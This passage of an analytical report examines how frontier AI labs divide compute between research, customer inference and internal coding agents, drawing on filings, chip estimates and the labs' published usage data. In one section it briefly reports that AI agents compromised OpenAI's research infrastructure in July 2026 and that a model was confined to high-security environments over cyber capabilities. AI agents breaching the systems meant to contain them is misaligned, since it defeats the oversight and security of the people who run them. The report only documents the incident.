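Changing an assumption that looks harmless to an investor thus moves the estimated research share from a seventh to two thirds. Even if we knew the margin, we couldn't work out R&D compute from it, because "everything else" covers more than R&D. It includes the compute used to answer free users' questions if an accountant treats those users as a cost of winning new customers, and it could include the coding agents that Anthropic's own staff use.

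*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built over several years to assign each job to the most suitable chips. The chips include Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD processors, and belong to several cloud providers. Because jobs can move, outsiders who know that Anthropic rents a particular building can't infer what it runs there.

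### Dollars that buy different amounts of compute

The third quarter also shows why spending is an imperfect guide to the number of chips. Anthropic's compute bill rose by 78% in three months, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $2 billion of charges for matching donations and to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs "significantly more" than the same capacity under its long contracts. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that this expense might explain why the company rushed to reserve capacity years ahead.

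Anthropic didn't put a number on "significantly more" in that passage. If the premium was 50% and Anthropic had no short-term compute in the second quarter, the $5 billion would have bought as much compute as $3.3 billion buys under a long contract, and Anthropic's usable compute would have grown by about 48% rather than 78%.

One deal suggests that the premium could be large. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with chips equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100s, and part of its neighbour, Colossus 2. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per chip-hour, about twice the top of the range that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI in 2024. The true price is lower because the sum also covers part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI also noted that the market price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30% during 2026.

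Contracts for future compute give some idea of what Anthropic expects. In the amended prospectus it reported $895.4 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half falls due before 2031, according to Sacra, and $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, about 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending. The $69.8 billion isn't a forecast of spending for those months, since Anthropic can sign more contracts and some of the money pays for equipment that will last for years. Tully added that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the value of its largest deals, so it must pay for the chips even if it has too few customers to use them. It could then give the spare chips to its researchers, whose share of compute would rise without anyone having planned it.

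In the amendment's discussion of risks, Anthropic also wrote that, based on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reported. The company defines this as a doubling of the pace of progress and treats it as a risk threshold. Anthropic has reason to word such a passage carefully, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. But it is also safer for a company to warn of a risk that never arrives than to omit one that does, and the warning does not include the estimates behind it.

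### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, but the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Almost $17 billion, close to half of the costs, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

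The payments to Microsoft may not all have been for chips, and OpenAI also rented from others, but the payments are close to an independent figure. Media reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute in 2025 at $16 billion, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about three times as much, $50 billion, in 2026.

Epoch AI concluded from reported figures that R&D and inference each took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. That split would put about $8 billion of the $16 billion toward each. R&D compute grew by about 60% from 2024, but its share of the total shrank because inference compute, used to serve customers, grew more than fourfold.

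Some people had predicted an even split between training and inference on theoretical grounds, before any lab's accounts were available. A developer can often reach the same quality either by spending more on training, so that a smaller model does the job and each answer costs less, or by training less and spending more on each answer. Suppose that spending ten times as much on training always cuts inference costs by a factor of ten. Training cost *T* times inference cost *I* then equals some constant *k*, so the total cost is *T* + *k*/*T*, which is smallest when *T* = √*k* and the two costs are equal. If the trade is less favourable, the best split is only moderately uneven. For example, when ten times the training cuts inference costs only by a factor of √10, training should cost half as much as inference.

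The argument is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only the training that goes into a model people use. It leaves out the experiments on which OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their R&D money. In 2024, OpenAI's final runs cost about a quarter as much as its inference, while all its R&D compute cost nearly three times as much as inference. The even split of 2025 is between inference and all R&D, so it doesn't confirm the theory. Spending on the two had very different growth rates and may simply have happened to cross that year.

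### A lab that is also a landlord

SpaceX owns both the Colossus data centres and the lab formerly called xAI, now SpaceXAI. It has had to report its results since going public in June 2026. In an earlier newsletter post, Parekh attributed the company's first profit since its listing to its AI business. SpaceX also rents out capacity to other labs, so the profit doesn't necessarily mean that its own lab's models are succeeding. Forlini reported that SpaceX's deals with Anthropic alone could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

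The same chips can appear twice in public accounts, as an AI investment by SpaceX and as a compute expense of Anthropic. Adding up AI companies' spending to estimate the total compute available for research would count these chips twice. Using SpaceX's spending on data centres to judge the scale of research at SpaceXAI would also include the chips that train and serve Claude.

### Counting chips from their power supply

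Analysts can estimate a lab's compute without knowing what it spent, because data centres need electricity in proportion to the chips in them. OpenAI has made this easier than other labs by disclosing that it had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures to H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a chip twice as fast as an H100 as two. It used the specifications of Nvidia's chips and servers, along with assumptions about which generations OpenAI was using.

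The conversion gives about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Power rose roughly threefold a year and computing speed about fourfold, because newer chips do more computation with the same power. An H100-equivalent took up about 1.6 kilowatts of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.1 kilowatts a year later.

Reported spending provides a check on the number of chips. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady rate during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents. At $2 per chip-hour, that many would cost $15.8 billion for the year, almost exactly the $16 billion that the media reported. The agreement is partly luck, since $1.50 or $3 would also have been defensible prices, but two unrelated kinds of evidence point to a similar number of chips.

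Anthropic's total is less certain. Epoch AI knew of about 500,000 H100-equivalents at an Amazon site in Indiana, and had an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a rival and had no obvious way to check that figure. Epoch AI estimated from such evidence that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic's bill for the last quarter of that year, about $3 billion, would have rented only about 680,000 at $2 an hour each. Some of the gap probably comes from chips that arrived late in the quarter, and Amazon's and Google's chips may be cheaper for the same speed. But the gap is still a reason to suspect that the true number is in the lower half of Epoch AI's range.

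Epoch AI has published estimates of this kind for five labs at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

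The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most precise because nearly all its chips were in two data centres whose size is well known. The estimate for DeepMind is the least precise because outsiders don't know how much of Google's compute served DeepMind. Epoch AI has a reasonable idea of how much Google owned, about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 4 million were running. Half of Google's compute goes to Google Cloud and the other half to internal uses, but DeepMind's share of each half is unknown.

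If 20% of the cloud half ran Gemini and DeepMind had 60% of the internal half, DeepMind's total would be 0.4 million plus 1.2 million, or 1.6 million, close to Epoch AI's median. With 10% and 40%, it would be 1 million, and with 40% and 85%, it would be 2.5 million. Google has published nothing that rules out any of these totals. DeepMind would have had more than half of Google's compute only if Gemini used more of the cloud half than the rest of Google used of the internal half, and Epoch AI guesses that Gemini didn't.

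Outside estimates suggest that Meta divided its AI chips about evenly between frontier models and recommender systems in mid-2025. Later that year, Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta's new lab industry-leading compute, and the company began renting large amounts from cloud providers. The split had probably changed by December, but outsiders don't know by how much.

### How fast the totals are growing

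Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compared the third-quarter figure with Anthropic's spending in all of 2023, which was $433 million. He put OpenAI's growth at about 3x a year. The quarterly reconstruction supports the 4x figure for Anthropic, since growth from $433 million to $7.4 billion in two years is a factor of 17, or a little over 4x a year.

Compute grows faster than spending when chips provide more compute per dollar, as they historically have, by about 30% a year. At that rate, tripling spending in a year buys 3.9 times the compute, close to the fourfold growth in OpenAI's fleet. In 2026, higher rental prices and short-term contracts worked against this by making compute more expensive.

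Growth at this rate can't continue for long unless chip supply grows faster. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the world total was tripling each year. If the two labs started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than global chip production. Global spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so Epoch AI thinks production could keep up only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

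### Internal inference inside the totals

None of these figures separately list the compute that labs use to run coding agents for their own researchers, and the amount is probably small enough to be hard to detect by subtracting other uses from the total. The *Compute Forecast* projected that such agents would use 5–10% of compute, which for Anthropic would have meant spending $0.5 billion to $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. An error of five percentage points in the assumed gross margin changes the estimate for serving customers by $0.85 billion, which could be enough to hide this spending or to suggest spending that didn't happen.

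Chip counts are no more sensitive to changes in how a lab uses its compute. If OpenAI had raised the share of its fleet that runs agents for its own staff from 5% to 10%, the change would have involved about 87,000 H100-equivalents, based on the fleet's estimated size at the end of 2025. The 90% interval for that size spans more than ten times as many.

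## Reported cases of how labs direct compute and researchers

A lab's total spending doesn't reveal whether it moved chips from one team to another. Such decisions occasionally become public, and most of the known cases involve OpenAI.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

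Less than a year later, the Superalignment team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024, Fortune) cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team had never received close to 20%. They said that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, that researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, and that senior managers routinely rejected the team's flex requests. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

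The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence once Altman returned. If they are right, a team's share of the chips depended partly on having a powerful advocate. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start, in which case OpenAI may never have budgeted for the promise.

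Kahn gives no figure for what the team received, so the share could have been 10% or less than 1%. The rejected requests are also hard to interpret without knowing how often managers rejected other teams' requests, since most research teams would use more chips if they could get them.

OpenAI did not publish the information an outsider would need to check the pledge: how much compute it had secured by July 2023, how much of that went to the problem, and over what period it meant to measure the share. Even the team didn't know how to do the calculation. One source told Kahn the promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

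Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's chips show how much these readings differ. If the compute "secured to date" was roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, it was about 103,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, the company had about 1.74 million.

| Reading of the pledge | H100-equivalents owed at the end of 2025 | Share of OpenAI's compute at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 2% of the 2023 stock, with most of the rest in the fourth year | 1,000 to 2,000 | about 0.1% |
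| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | about 5,000 | 0.3% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | about 21,000 | 1.2% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | about 349,000 | 20% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the last reading, though a casual reader would probably choose it. The first three readings would all give larger amounts if OpenAI also counted chips it had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI's compute grew so fast that a promise that sounded like a fifth of the company's resources could have come to about a hundredth of them within two and a half years.

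The wording of the commitment also became looser. The original promise covered the alignment of superintelligent systems, and OpenAI had described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. In a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment of 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to devote 20% to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then described the commitment as covering safety efforts "across the entire company", in a post quoted by NDTV (2024). Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could apparently count its existing product safety work towards the 20%.

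But OpenAI pledged the compute to a research problem and said it expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore have given the Superalignment team little compute and still kept the pledge, either by spending the compute elsewhere on the same problem or by spending most of it later in the four-year period, which ends in July 2027. The press reports are good evidence that the team at the centre of the effort got far less than its members expected, but establishing that OpenAI broke the pledge as written would require the company's internal records.

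### Moving chips between models in 2026

OpenAI reported that in July 2026 it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it under tighter restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new environment. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

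After preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI imposed a second restriction on 7 August, requiring researchers to run Astra only in higher-security environments. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. By the earlier calculation, the other models had started with about 2.9 times as many chips, so their increase offset about 85% of the fall.

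If we call Astra's allocation before the restriction 100, the other models had about 293. A week later, Astra had 41 and the others had 343. The total fell by just over 2%, from 393 to 384, while Astra's share fell from about 25% to 11%.

These shares are a poor guide to how OpenAI normally divides its chips. They cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, so they leave out pre-training and the compute used to serve customers. The starting point was also unusual, because most of Astra's compute between 20 July and 6 August went to runs that tested new safety and security measures. Astra's ordinary share may have been quite different, and some of the later decline could have come from such tests finishing on schedule.

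Still, the two restrictions had different effects on total reinforcement learning compute. The total fell after the July restriction, which applied to a service that many projects shared. It barely changed after the August restriction, which applied to one class of models. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers using the chips for other work instead, and that it matches what researchers reported. One week of data can't prove that the August restriction caused the whole rise in other models' allocation, but such a quick replacement would be surprising if researchers had no other experiments waiting. An anonymous ChinaTalk reader had earlier described experiments queuing for compute in this way.

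A limit on a single model therefore slows work on that model without necessarily leaving chips idle. How much it slows the lab depends on how the lab then uses the chips. The lab may lose little if researchers use them to test a training method on an older model and the method later works on Astra. It loses more if they run experiments that had previously seemed not worth running. OpenAI's percentages count chips, so they can't be used to tell these cases apart. The company argues that debates about slowing AI development should consider where restricted compute goes. To slow a lab's research as a whole, a regulator would have to limit the shared pool of compute, or at least the uses the lab could move it to.

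### How managers choose between projects

In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet every one to two months. Chen said allocating compute was one way to communicate priorities to the research organisation, which had about 500 people. Researchers are "very creative" in trying to get chips through backroom deals. Chen said the hardest decisions are those to leave a project unfunded.

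Chen also said that exploratory research took more compute than training "the actual artifact". He gave no percentage, but his statement agrees with Epoch AI's finding that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If OpenAI had used its ranking to give chips to the projects it valued most before the August episode, the chips it took from Astra probably went to projects it valued somewhat less. The loss from the restriction would then be the difference in value between Astra and those projects.

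Researchers disagree about how well labs allocate compute and staff. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a hypothetical company with 900 times as much research labour. One thought better allocation would add little because the use of chips was already highly optimised. Another expected large gains because executives can't absorb all the information they need and parts of a company may work on things of doubtful value. The interviewers found all five through their professional networks.

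Managers must also divide compute between research and customers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier companies and four who had left them. In ten interviews, researchers said limited compute might lead labs to keep their best research models to themselves, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. But in ten interviews, researchers also gave financial pressure as a reason to release such models. A startup founder said labs need growing revenue because they have to keep raising billions of dollars. These are forecasts about future models, and Field and colleagues did not collect figures on how any lab divided its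 chips at the time.

### What researchers wait for

Before coding agents became capable, researchers spent much of their time on code. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Their descriptions suggested that they spent relatively little time forming hypotheses and planning experiments, and much more writing and debugging code. Coding remained a core part of the job even for senior researchers. One had spent at least a month on variants of a single model component, and estimated that an AI system able to do such work would automate 60% of the job. Another thought the same ability would save only "hours or days in a multi-month project". Owen relied on the recollections of this small group and did not measure how they spent their time.

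According to interviews that Forethought published, coding time typically limited small experiments, and compute limited large ones. One researcher said there was already a backlog of runs. Faster coding would therefore speed up work on small experiments but also add runs to the queue for chips. Compute also came up as a possible limit on automated research in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, more than twice as often as data.

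By 2026, labs were describing new bottlenecks. At Anthropic, one was human review of code. Another was capacity, because staff came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. Anthropic gave no figures for either problem, so outsiders can't tell, for example, whether a code change waits an hour or a week for review.

Anthropic now also has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they enter its codebase. In a retrospective test, the company found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human reviewers presumably missed those bugs, so the test is evidence that Claude finds mistakes people miss. It is weak evidence that Claude could replace human reviewers, because it didn't include the bugs that people catch, and Claude might miss some of those.

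In technical support, by contrast, OpenAI reported that demand for human help fell. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, and attendance declined in 2026. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for help. OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved, while its researchers' agents were doing more technical support. Better infrastructure could also have reduced questions, but colleagues told OpenAI that agents were particularly good at this kind of troubleshooting.

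An employee quoted by Anthropic also said that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script running, and now ask Claude. Asking Claude is faster, but the employee regretted each "lost bid for human collaboration". The change could also cause practical problems if the people who maintain a system learn less about what keeps going wrong with it.

### Whether labs move people to the bottleneck

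None of the public accounts clearly shows a lab moving staff from one kind of work to another because the second was holding up research, though a few come close.

One of the OpenAI teams that held office hours stopped them entirely and spent the time on other improvements to its systems. Agents had apparently freed some staff time, but the company didn't say how many people or hours were involved. The case shows people leaving a task that needed them less, but not whether their new work addressed anything that was slowing research down.

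Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI had spent six months strengthening its pre-training and building a "superstar team" around it. This sounds like a lab assigning people to an area where it was weak, but Chen didn't say whether the team's members came from other projects or from outside the company, or what they had stopped doing. He was also speaking days after Google released Gemini 3, and had good reason to reassure listeners that OpenAI could compete.

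Other moves involved people or products but no known bottleneck. OpenAI reassigned the remaining members of the Superalignment team within the company, but Kahn doesn't report where they went. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz said in an interview with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, transcribed by Versolexis, that the company was shutting down video generation to concentrate on a "super app" for business and coding. That would change what OpenAI sells. It might also free researchers and chips for other work, but the exchange doesn't show that it did.

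Anthropic described a bottleneck in human review and responded with an automated reviewer, which uses compute instead of staff. It did not report moving engineers into reviewing. If labs often respond this way, a record of job changes would leave out much of the adjustment, and one would have to look at what the labs' agents do.

### Why these cases became public

Chen's figures imply that OpenAI's research leaders make between 1,800 and 3,600 project assessments a year. Only a handful of the results are public, and they are unlikely to be typical, because people have little reason to tell journalists about a team that got the chips it asked for and finished its experiment.

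The Superalignment shortage became news because OpenAI had made a public promise and the team's leaders resigned. Disputes like this reveal refused requests more often than granted ones. But people also had reasons not to talk. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised it, and Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and would change it. While it was in force, other shortages could have gone unreported, so we can't judge from the one known case how common they were.

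Companies select differently when they publish cases themselves. OpenAI chose which workloads to analyse and reported percentages without the underlying numbers of chips. Fortune noted that the company's post named no individual author. Anthropic chose which employees' remarks to print, though it included some unflattering ones. Chen was speaking partly to people OpenAI might want to hire, and described at length how it competed with Meta for researchers. These cases are useful evidence that certain things happened but can't reliably show how often they happen.

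Interviews by outsiders avoid some of this selection but introduce other kinds. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only 25 agreed to take part. The interviewers promised anonymity, which probably made it easier to speak freely, and replaced employers' names with general descriptions such as "Frontier AI Company". Readers therefore can't use the interviews to compare how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta allocate their chips.

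## Usage and output data published by OpenAI and Anthropic

A lab's own logs, unlike reported cases, cover every code change and agent session. Anthropic published figures from its logs in June 2026. OpenAI did the same in September and added an update in November. Most of these figures measure activity, such as lines of code, hours of agent runtime or number of experiments, rather than research progress.

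### How Anthropic counts Claude's code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

The 80% covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic's software could attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because the software misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other programs generate. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

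The share of code attributed to AI can depend heavily on what is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim of 90% by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and estimated that AI then wrote only about half of the merged lines. The share was probably closer to 90% if all code of any use was counted, including scripts run only once. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* uses an even looser definition, saying that teams write 70–90% of their code "with Claude Code assistance", which could include lines that a person typed after asking for help.

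Anthropic's best-known figure is that its engineers now merge eight times as much code as they used to. In the same article, the company describes the baseline both as the average for 2021 to 2025 and as the level in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so these baselines differ only because the first includes 2025, when output was already rising. Kwa, who takes the baseline to be 2021 to 2024, gives the multiple as 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 in the second. If 2025 as a whole averaged 1.7 times the earlier level, the average for 2021 to 2025, with each year counted equally, would be 1.14 times that level. Eight times this average would be about nine times the output of 2024.

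Anthropic also attributes the eightfold rise to the "typical engineer", but Kwa notes that the figure is a mean, the total amount of code divided by the number of contributors. A few people who run many agents could therefore account for much of the rise. Anyone who has written code in the past twelve months counts as a contributor, so the average falls if sales staff begin making small changes with Claude's help and rises if occasional contributors stop. Kwa doubts that changes in who contributes explain much of the increase.

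If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, as the two headline figures indicate, the other 20% is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more code than before they had agents, and one employee told colleagues about writing none for five months. So Claude's true share is probably well above 80%, or automatically generated code has grown a lot. Claude's share would have to be about 94% for other code to have fallen to half its 2024 level.

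### What the extra lines are worth

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. It also says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the code, though there are others.

Another is that AI systems may use more lines to do the same job. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. Ten developers completed tasks of both kinds, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task with AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4. But AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, and newer models don't seem much wordier, so Kwa thinks most of the rise from 2.5 times to 8 times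 reflects code that does more. This argument is weaker if engineers have become less strict about padding because they have more code to read.

Some of the new code may also come from "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI makes them quick. At METR, Kwa has seen people build a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the increase in useful code is closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. Neither has data on the value of Anthropic's code, so how far to discount the increase is a guess.

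Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's service for developers to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic had long put off such work and is unlikely to have assigned someone to it for four years. Counting the fixes as four years of engineering would therefore overstate what the company gained.

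Anthropic reports a smaller increase in pull requests than in lines of code. A pull request is a set of changes that an engineer proposes as one unit, usually to add a feature or fix a bug. By January 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging 67% more pull requests per day, as they used Claude Code more. Lines of code per person had risen 2.5-fold by the last quarter of 2025. If the two figures share a baseline, which Anthropic doesn't specify for the 67%, the average pull request had grown by about half. Anthropic calls pull requests an incomplete measure but a close proxy for what its teams care about, such as shipping features. By that measure, the gain at the end of 2025 was closer to 1.7-fold than 2.5-fold. But engineers can split or combine pull requests as they like, so a pull request isn't a fixed unit of work.

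The amount of code being written has grown outside the labs too. Anthropic mentions that GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is developed, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026. GitHub also gained users, so commits per person grew by less. Even so, the world's programmers probably didn't accomplish 14 times as much as the year before, and a large rise in code at an AI lab may likewise exceed the rise in what its staff accomplish.

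Anthropic's staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code. Many think it was worse than their human colleagues' code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026. If they are right, an average line merged in 2026 is no worse than one from 2024, leaving aside any padding.

### Success rates and their judges

Both companies have also tried to measure whether the agents do what people ask of them. Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty: trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. On open-ended tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and found in about two hours that a debugging option was causing the crashes. Anthropic says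 this would normally have taken a person two to three days.

A Claude model rates a session as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A model can rate far more sessions than people could read, but it may miss the same errors that the Claude agent missed. It also can't account for bugs that appear weeks after the session.

A rule that depends on corrections also becomes less reliable as people use agents more, because an engineer who reads every line will correct more mistakes than one with eight times as much code to review. If staff checked Claude's work less closely in May than in November, some of the rise in success reflects mistakes that nobody noticed. Anthropic's report that human review had become a bottleneck makes this more plausible.

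The mix of tasks may also have changed. Suppose that half of the open-ended tasks are debugging, where an agent succeeds 90% of the time, and half are design, where it succeeds 30% of the time, for an overall rate of 60%. If users learn what the agent is good at and give it four debugging tasks for every design task, the rate rises to 78% with no improvement in the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that changing workloads can cause short-term fluctuations. But most of the improvement is probably real, because only an extreme change in the mix could raise the rate by 50 points, and users who trust an agent more may also give it harder work, which would lower the rate.

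OpenAI reports success rates for tasks grouped by how long they would take a person, as estimated by an AI system. An AI classifier checks for evidence of how each task turned out, and OpenAI excludes tasks whose outcome is uncertain. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI said it drew a random 2% of conversations from January to July 2026. Success rates generally rose over that period at several levels of difficulty. The method works best for tasks with a visible result, such as code that passes its tests. The figures leave out tasks whose results are hard to check, and agents may do worse on those.

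OpenAI counts a task as a success even if a human helped. In the last six months of its data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If agents had succeeded at, say, 60% of these tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. Anthropic doesn't count a session that needed correction as a success, so the two companies' success rates aren't comparable.

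The venture investor Tunguz treated OpenAI's figure as a "defect rate" of about 50% and estimated that half the runtime of agents left running overnight would produce finished work. But the figure covers only tasks that succeeded, and an intervention may be a one-line reply that takes a minute. It is weak evidence of how much time the agents save researchers. A researcher who spends five minutes steering a six-hour task saves most of a day, but may save nothing if they also have to find a subtle error in the result.

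On 18 November OpenAI published an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents were now completing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software. Because success varies so much between types of task, an overall success rate depends heavily on which tasks people hand over.

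### Agent time at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers came to rely on agents within a few months. Until June 2026, the research organisation's agents ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

Kahn (2026) described this in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* as more than three days of research output for each day a human researcher works. But OpenAI measured runtime, not output. A ratio of 3.1 comes to about 25 hours of agent time per researcher per workday, slightly more than one agent running nonstop for a day. As Tunguz pointed out, the ratio may partly reflect agents running overnight.

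An hour of agent time can accomplish much more or much less than an hour of a person's time. When Claude found the faulty debugging option, two agent hours replaced two or three days of human work. But if four agents try the same problem and the researcher keeps one answer, three quarters of the agent time produces nothing anyone uses. And if runtime includes waiting, an agent that watches a training run for ten hours adds 1.25 agent-workdays to the total, though a person would check the run a few times and do other work in between.

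Runtime can also be a misleading measure of progress, because a new model that did the same tasks in half the time would halve the number of agent-workdays while making researchers more productive. The number rose anyway, so researchers must have been giving agents more or longer tasks.

The total also combines people with very different levels of use. By June, the heaviest 1% of Codex users across OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. OpenAI tracks how many researchers run four or more agents at once, and that number is growing. The measure uses each person's daily peak and includes subagents that an agent starts by itself, so a researcher can qualify with a single request that an agent divides into four parts.

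Agent use has grown outside research too. OpenAI reported that among active users in its research department, median output from its AI tools, measured in tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. The rise was 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. These increases in tokens don't show that the amount of work done rose by the same factor in any of these departments.

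### A lower bound on internal inference

OpenAI also put a dollar value on its agents' work, which helps estimate how much compute goes to internal inference, a figure missing from the company accounts. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges developers for access to its models (API prices). At the 90th percentile, researchers used more than $7,000 a day. Tunguz puts the median in late March at $14 a day, which implies a more than 40-fold rise in less than five months.

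These two numbers set a minimum for the average. At least half of the researchers used $600 or more, and a tenth used $7,000 or more. The average is lowest if everyone below the median used nothing, everyone between the median and the 90th percentile used exactly $600, and the top tenth used exactly $7,000:

0.5 × $0 + 0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000 = $940 per researcher per day.

That comes to $235 million a year for every 1,000 researchers, assuming 250 working days. At 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher, each agent-workday costs $300 or more. For comparison, the agents in one of Anthropic's research tests used about $18,000 of compute in 800 hours, or $180 per eight-hour day.

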